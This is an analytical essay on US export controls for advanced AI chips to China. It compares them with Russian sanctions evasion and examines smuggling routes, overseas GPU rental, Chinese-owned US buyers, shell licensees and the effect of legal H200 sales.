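*To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used shipping records from neutral countries and found that multinationals based in sanctioning countries sold less of the banned goods to Russia, while local companies sold more. This gives some support to the US decision to exempt American-owned buyers from the November 2026 licence rule for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. However, the multinationals also exported more to countries friendly to Russia, which might have passed some of the goods on to it.

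### How much more Russia paid

Most studies find that Russian buyers paid much more. A Bank of Finland study found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, but by only 9% for other customers (The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2026). It also found increases of 25% to 55% in Turkey, relative to other exports (Ukrinform, *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*). Russia's spending on Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so each bearing cost about twice as much, and the dollar value alone would have given the false impression that the trade was growing rapidly.

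American chips are more comparable to Nvidia's products. Atradius, a trade credit insurer, cites research that found Russia paid 2.2 times as much for Analog Devices parts in 2023 as in 2021, and 2.6 times as much for Texas Instruments parts.

These results depend on the method. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a later edition of the same series, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid. When they compared the prices Russia paid to all its suppliers with world prices, the premium was below 50% for most of the war. Egorov and colleagues found no extra increase in the price per kilogram of sanctioned goods up to the end of 2023, possibly because Russian buyers had switched to cheaper or lower-quality versions.

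In December 2023 the United States threatened penalties against foreign banks that financed Russia's military industry, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate jump in the premium Russia paid for Chinese goods. The premium grew as Russia became more dependent on Chinese suppliers, so a high price can reflect a seller's bargaining power as well as the cost of avoiding the authorities.

### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

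AI chips are probably easier to control than the small chips used in missiles. Texas Instruments sells billions of small chips through distributors, many for less than a dollar each, and a missile needs only a handful. Nvidia designs most of the restricted AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. The servers that hold them have serial numbers and need a building with a large power supply. In principle, Nvidia and the server builders could track most of these servers to their first owner, which wouldn't be feasible for a part like a one-dollar voltage regulator.

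Russia could also buy alternatives from China, a huge manufacturing country, but China has no comparable foreign supplier of advanced AI chips. Huawei's chips can replace some of Nvidia's, but not yet for the most demanding training.

Other differences make displacement more likely. Nvidia's chips are worth so much per kilogram that a long detour adds almost nothing to their price. By late 2026, sellers in China were asking five or six times the American price for a B300 server, a larger markup than most estimates for Russia. Unlike the chips in a missile, AI chips can also be used remotely, so an AI company can use them in Malaysia.

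The estimate for Russia, that about half the trade came back, is therefore a poor forecast for AI chips. But the bans neither stopped that trade nor merely redirected it, which makes it less plausible that closing a route would do either.

### Has smuggling moved around Asia?

The dates when the alleged schemes began do not fit a pattern of smugglers retreating from one country to the next. The main cases seem to show that pattern when read in the order they became public, from Singapore in early 2025 to Thailand and then Taiwan and Japan in 2026.

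| Case | Became public | Alleged scheme began | Places on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia | February 2025 | November 2023 | Singapore, Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor | November 2025 | September 2023 | Thailand, Malaysia |
| Supermicro | March 2026 | Late 2023 | Southeast Asia, reportedly Thailand |
| Keelung | May 2026 | February 2025 | Taiwan, Japan, Indonesia, Hong Kong |
| Greg Lui | October 2026 | 2023 | Malaysia, Singapore |

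Smugglers were allegedly using Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at about the same time. The apparent movement of smuggling between them is largely due to how long each investigation took. The Keelung plan dates from the month Singapore charged its first three defendants, but no public evidence connects the two.

TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) lists several American cases with routes through Malaysia, Thailand and an unnamed Southeast Asian country. Such a list shows which routes investigators found but can't show whether one grew because another closed.

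Malaysia's experience is better evidence that smugglers can keep using a route after enforcement tightens. A syndicate allegedly sent AI servers through Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026, 15 months after Malaysia began requiring permits and four months after officers seized 72 servers there. The smugglers may have expected losses too small to justify a new route.

The US licence rule of November 2026 could test whether closing one route moves smuggling elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and restores an earlier licence requirement for several wider groups of countries, which include Vietnam but not the Philippines. Taiwan's trade statistics should show whether exports of expensive servers to the countries the rule covers fall while those to the Philippines rise. The figures for the first few months will arrive in 2027.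 A rise in the Philippines would not prove smuggling, since an honest cloud company also has a reason to build where it doesn't need a licence. Researchers would have to check whether the Philippines had gained enough data-centre capacity to run the servers.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Johor receives its results over the internet. The servers may have entered Malaysia under an accurate declaration and never left, in which case customs officers would find no violation. ChinaTalk estimates rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate of smuggled capacity.

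Until November 2026, companies could generally use foreign data centres legally to get around limits on physical shipments. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop this. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), BIS did not estimate how much computing power was involved. That will make it hard to judge whether the rule worked.

The rule applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent based there. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s (95 eight-chip servers), or about 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one if they share work and data as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

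A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. That would be inconvenient for training one large model, which needs fast links between the chips, but quite practical for running a finished model for many users.

The licence requirement covers the export, re-export or transfer of chips by someone who knows about the prohibited use. It also covers a later transfer if the use has changed. Chips already installed are harder to deal with. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies above the limit when the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should worry a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it will matter less to one that plans to run its existing hardware until it wears out.

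A Chinese customer could also rent chips through a Singaporean company that hides who owns it, much as a pass-through company hides the buyer of a server.

Closing the legal option of renting chips in foreign data centres could make smuggling more attractive. If some customers buy smuggled servers instead, the rule will have reduced China's rented computing power but enlarged the grey market. That could still be worthwhile for Washington, because a company that used to rent 10,000 chips will struggle to smuggle in as many.

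### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Companies can also buy chips inside the United States, where a sale needs no export licence. In November 2026 CBS News reported that at least two Chinese-owned companies in California were buying Nvidia's most advanced products. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) names them as RiCloud AI and Aivres. Some of the chips were later leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

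*CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, is a subsidiary of Yuxing InfoTech. RiCloud is one of Nvidia's preferred partners, which gives it priority access to chips and technical support. Nvidia's filings count sales to RiCloud as US sales, so an estimate of chip sales to Chinese-owned companies based on those filings would leave out RiCloud's chips.

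Aivres changed its name after the US blacklisted its Chinese parent, according to ChinaTechNews' *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). It has also reportedly supplied Megaspeed.

These purchases show where displaced demand could go, but they are not clear evidence of displacement, because CBS examined business relationships going back to 2023, before most of the recent enforcement. The November rule now requires a licence in most cases to send the chips on to Malaysia or Singapore. But it regulates exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese-owned company that buys chips in San Jose and rents them out from a data centre in California.

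### Licences for companies with empty offices

A false buyer can also apply for a licence. In November 2026 The New York Times visited the addresses of two Chinese companies that the US had approved to buy H200s and found empty offices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Receptionists in the buildings did not know the companies. Some of the companies' executives had links to businesses that the US had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military.

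One of the two was New Matrix, a Beijing company cleared to assemble H200 servers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, says New Matrix has ties to Wise Road, which is on a US blacklist. An assembler is a particularly risky licence holder because it will pass the chips on to other companies. The US rule requires the recipient to screen those companies, and it is hard to see how a company with no visible staff would screen them.

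An empty office doesn't prove that either company diverted or even received chips, because a genuine business may register one address and work at another. But Hao Global also operated from a vacant office, and a visit before approval would have cost very little compared with the value of the chips.

BIS may have been too rushed to make such visits. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told The New York Times that neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia seemed to be checking properly that buyers followed the licence terms.

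A licence obtained this way is worse for customs than a forged one, because an officer who checks it with BIS will learn that it is real and let the servers go.

### Do legal sales replace smuggling or hide it?

The best evidence that legal sales reduce smuggling comes from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth before the US stopped sales in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over the next three months, at least $1 billion worth of banned, more powerful chips reportedly entered China. When Washington lifted the H20 ban in July, grey-market demand seemed to fall.

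This evidence is only suggestive. Epoch AI doesn't say how large the fall was, and Beijing soon imposed its own restrictions on the H20, so legal sales never properly resumed. It is unclear whether grey-market sales then recovered.

Prices also suggest that a large legal supply would hurt smugglers. Nvidia quoted Chinese companies $27,000 for an H200, which has about the processing power of one H100. A B300 server at $3 million costs $150,000 per H100-equivalent. Even if the rest of the server doubled the cost of the H200, the buyer would get the same processing power for about a third of the price. Some buyers need a Blackwell for its memory or speed, but many buyers of older A100s would presumably prefer a cheaper H200.

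Very few licensed H200s had reached China by July 2026, as Quaggin reported, and Beijing's import limits kept many out after that. The high grey-market prices of 2026 therefore don't show that legal sales fail to reduce smuggling.

There is also good reason to fear that licences will give smugglers cover. When the US banned every H100-class chip from China, anyone selling one there had to explain how it got in. Now a seller can claim that it came in under a licence. An H100 board looks much like an H200 board, and a licensed company could import its full allowance and resell part of it. The empty offices suggest that some applicants could do this without much scrutiny. However, no case of a licensed H200 reaching the wrong user seems to be public, so this fear is based more on weak checks than on known diversion.

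A small, poorly checked quota is probably the worst arrangement for reducing smuggling, because it supplies too few chips to lower prices but enough licences to confuse investigators. A large quota would put more smugglers out of business, but it would also give China much of what they had been selling. BIS had approved more than 879,000 chips by May 2026. If those were all H200s and were all delivered, they would provide about a third more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.
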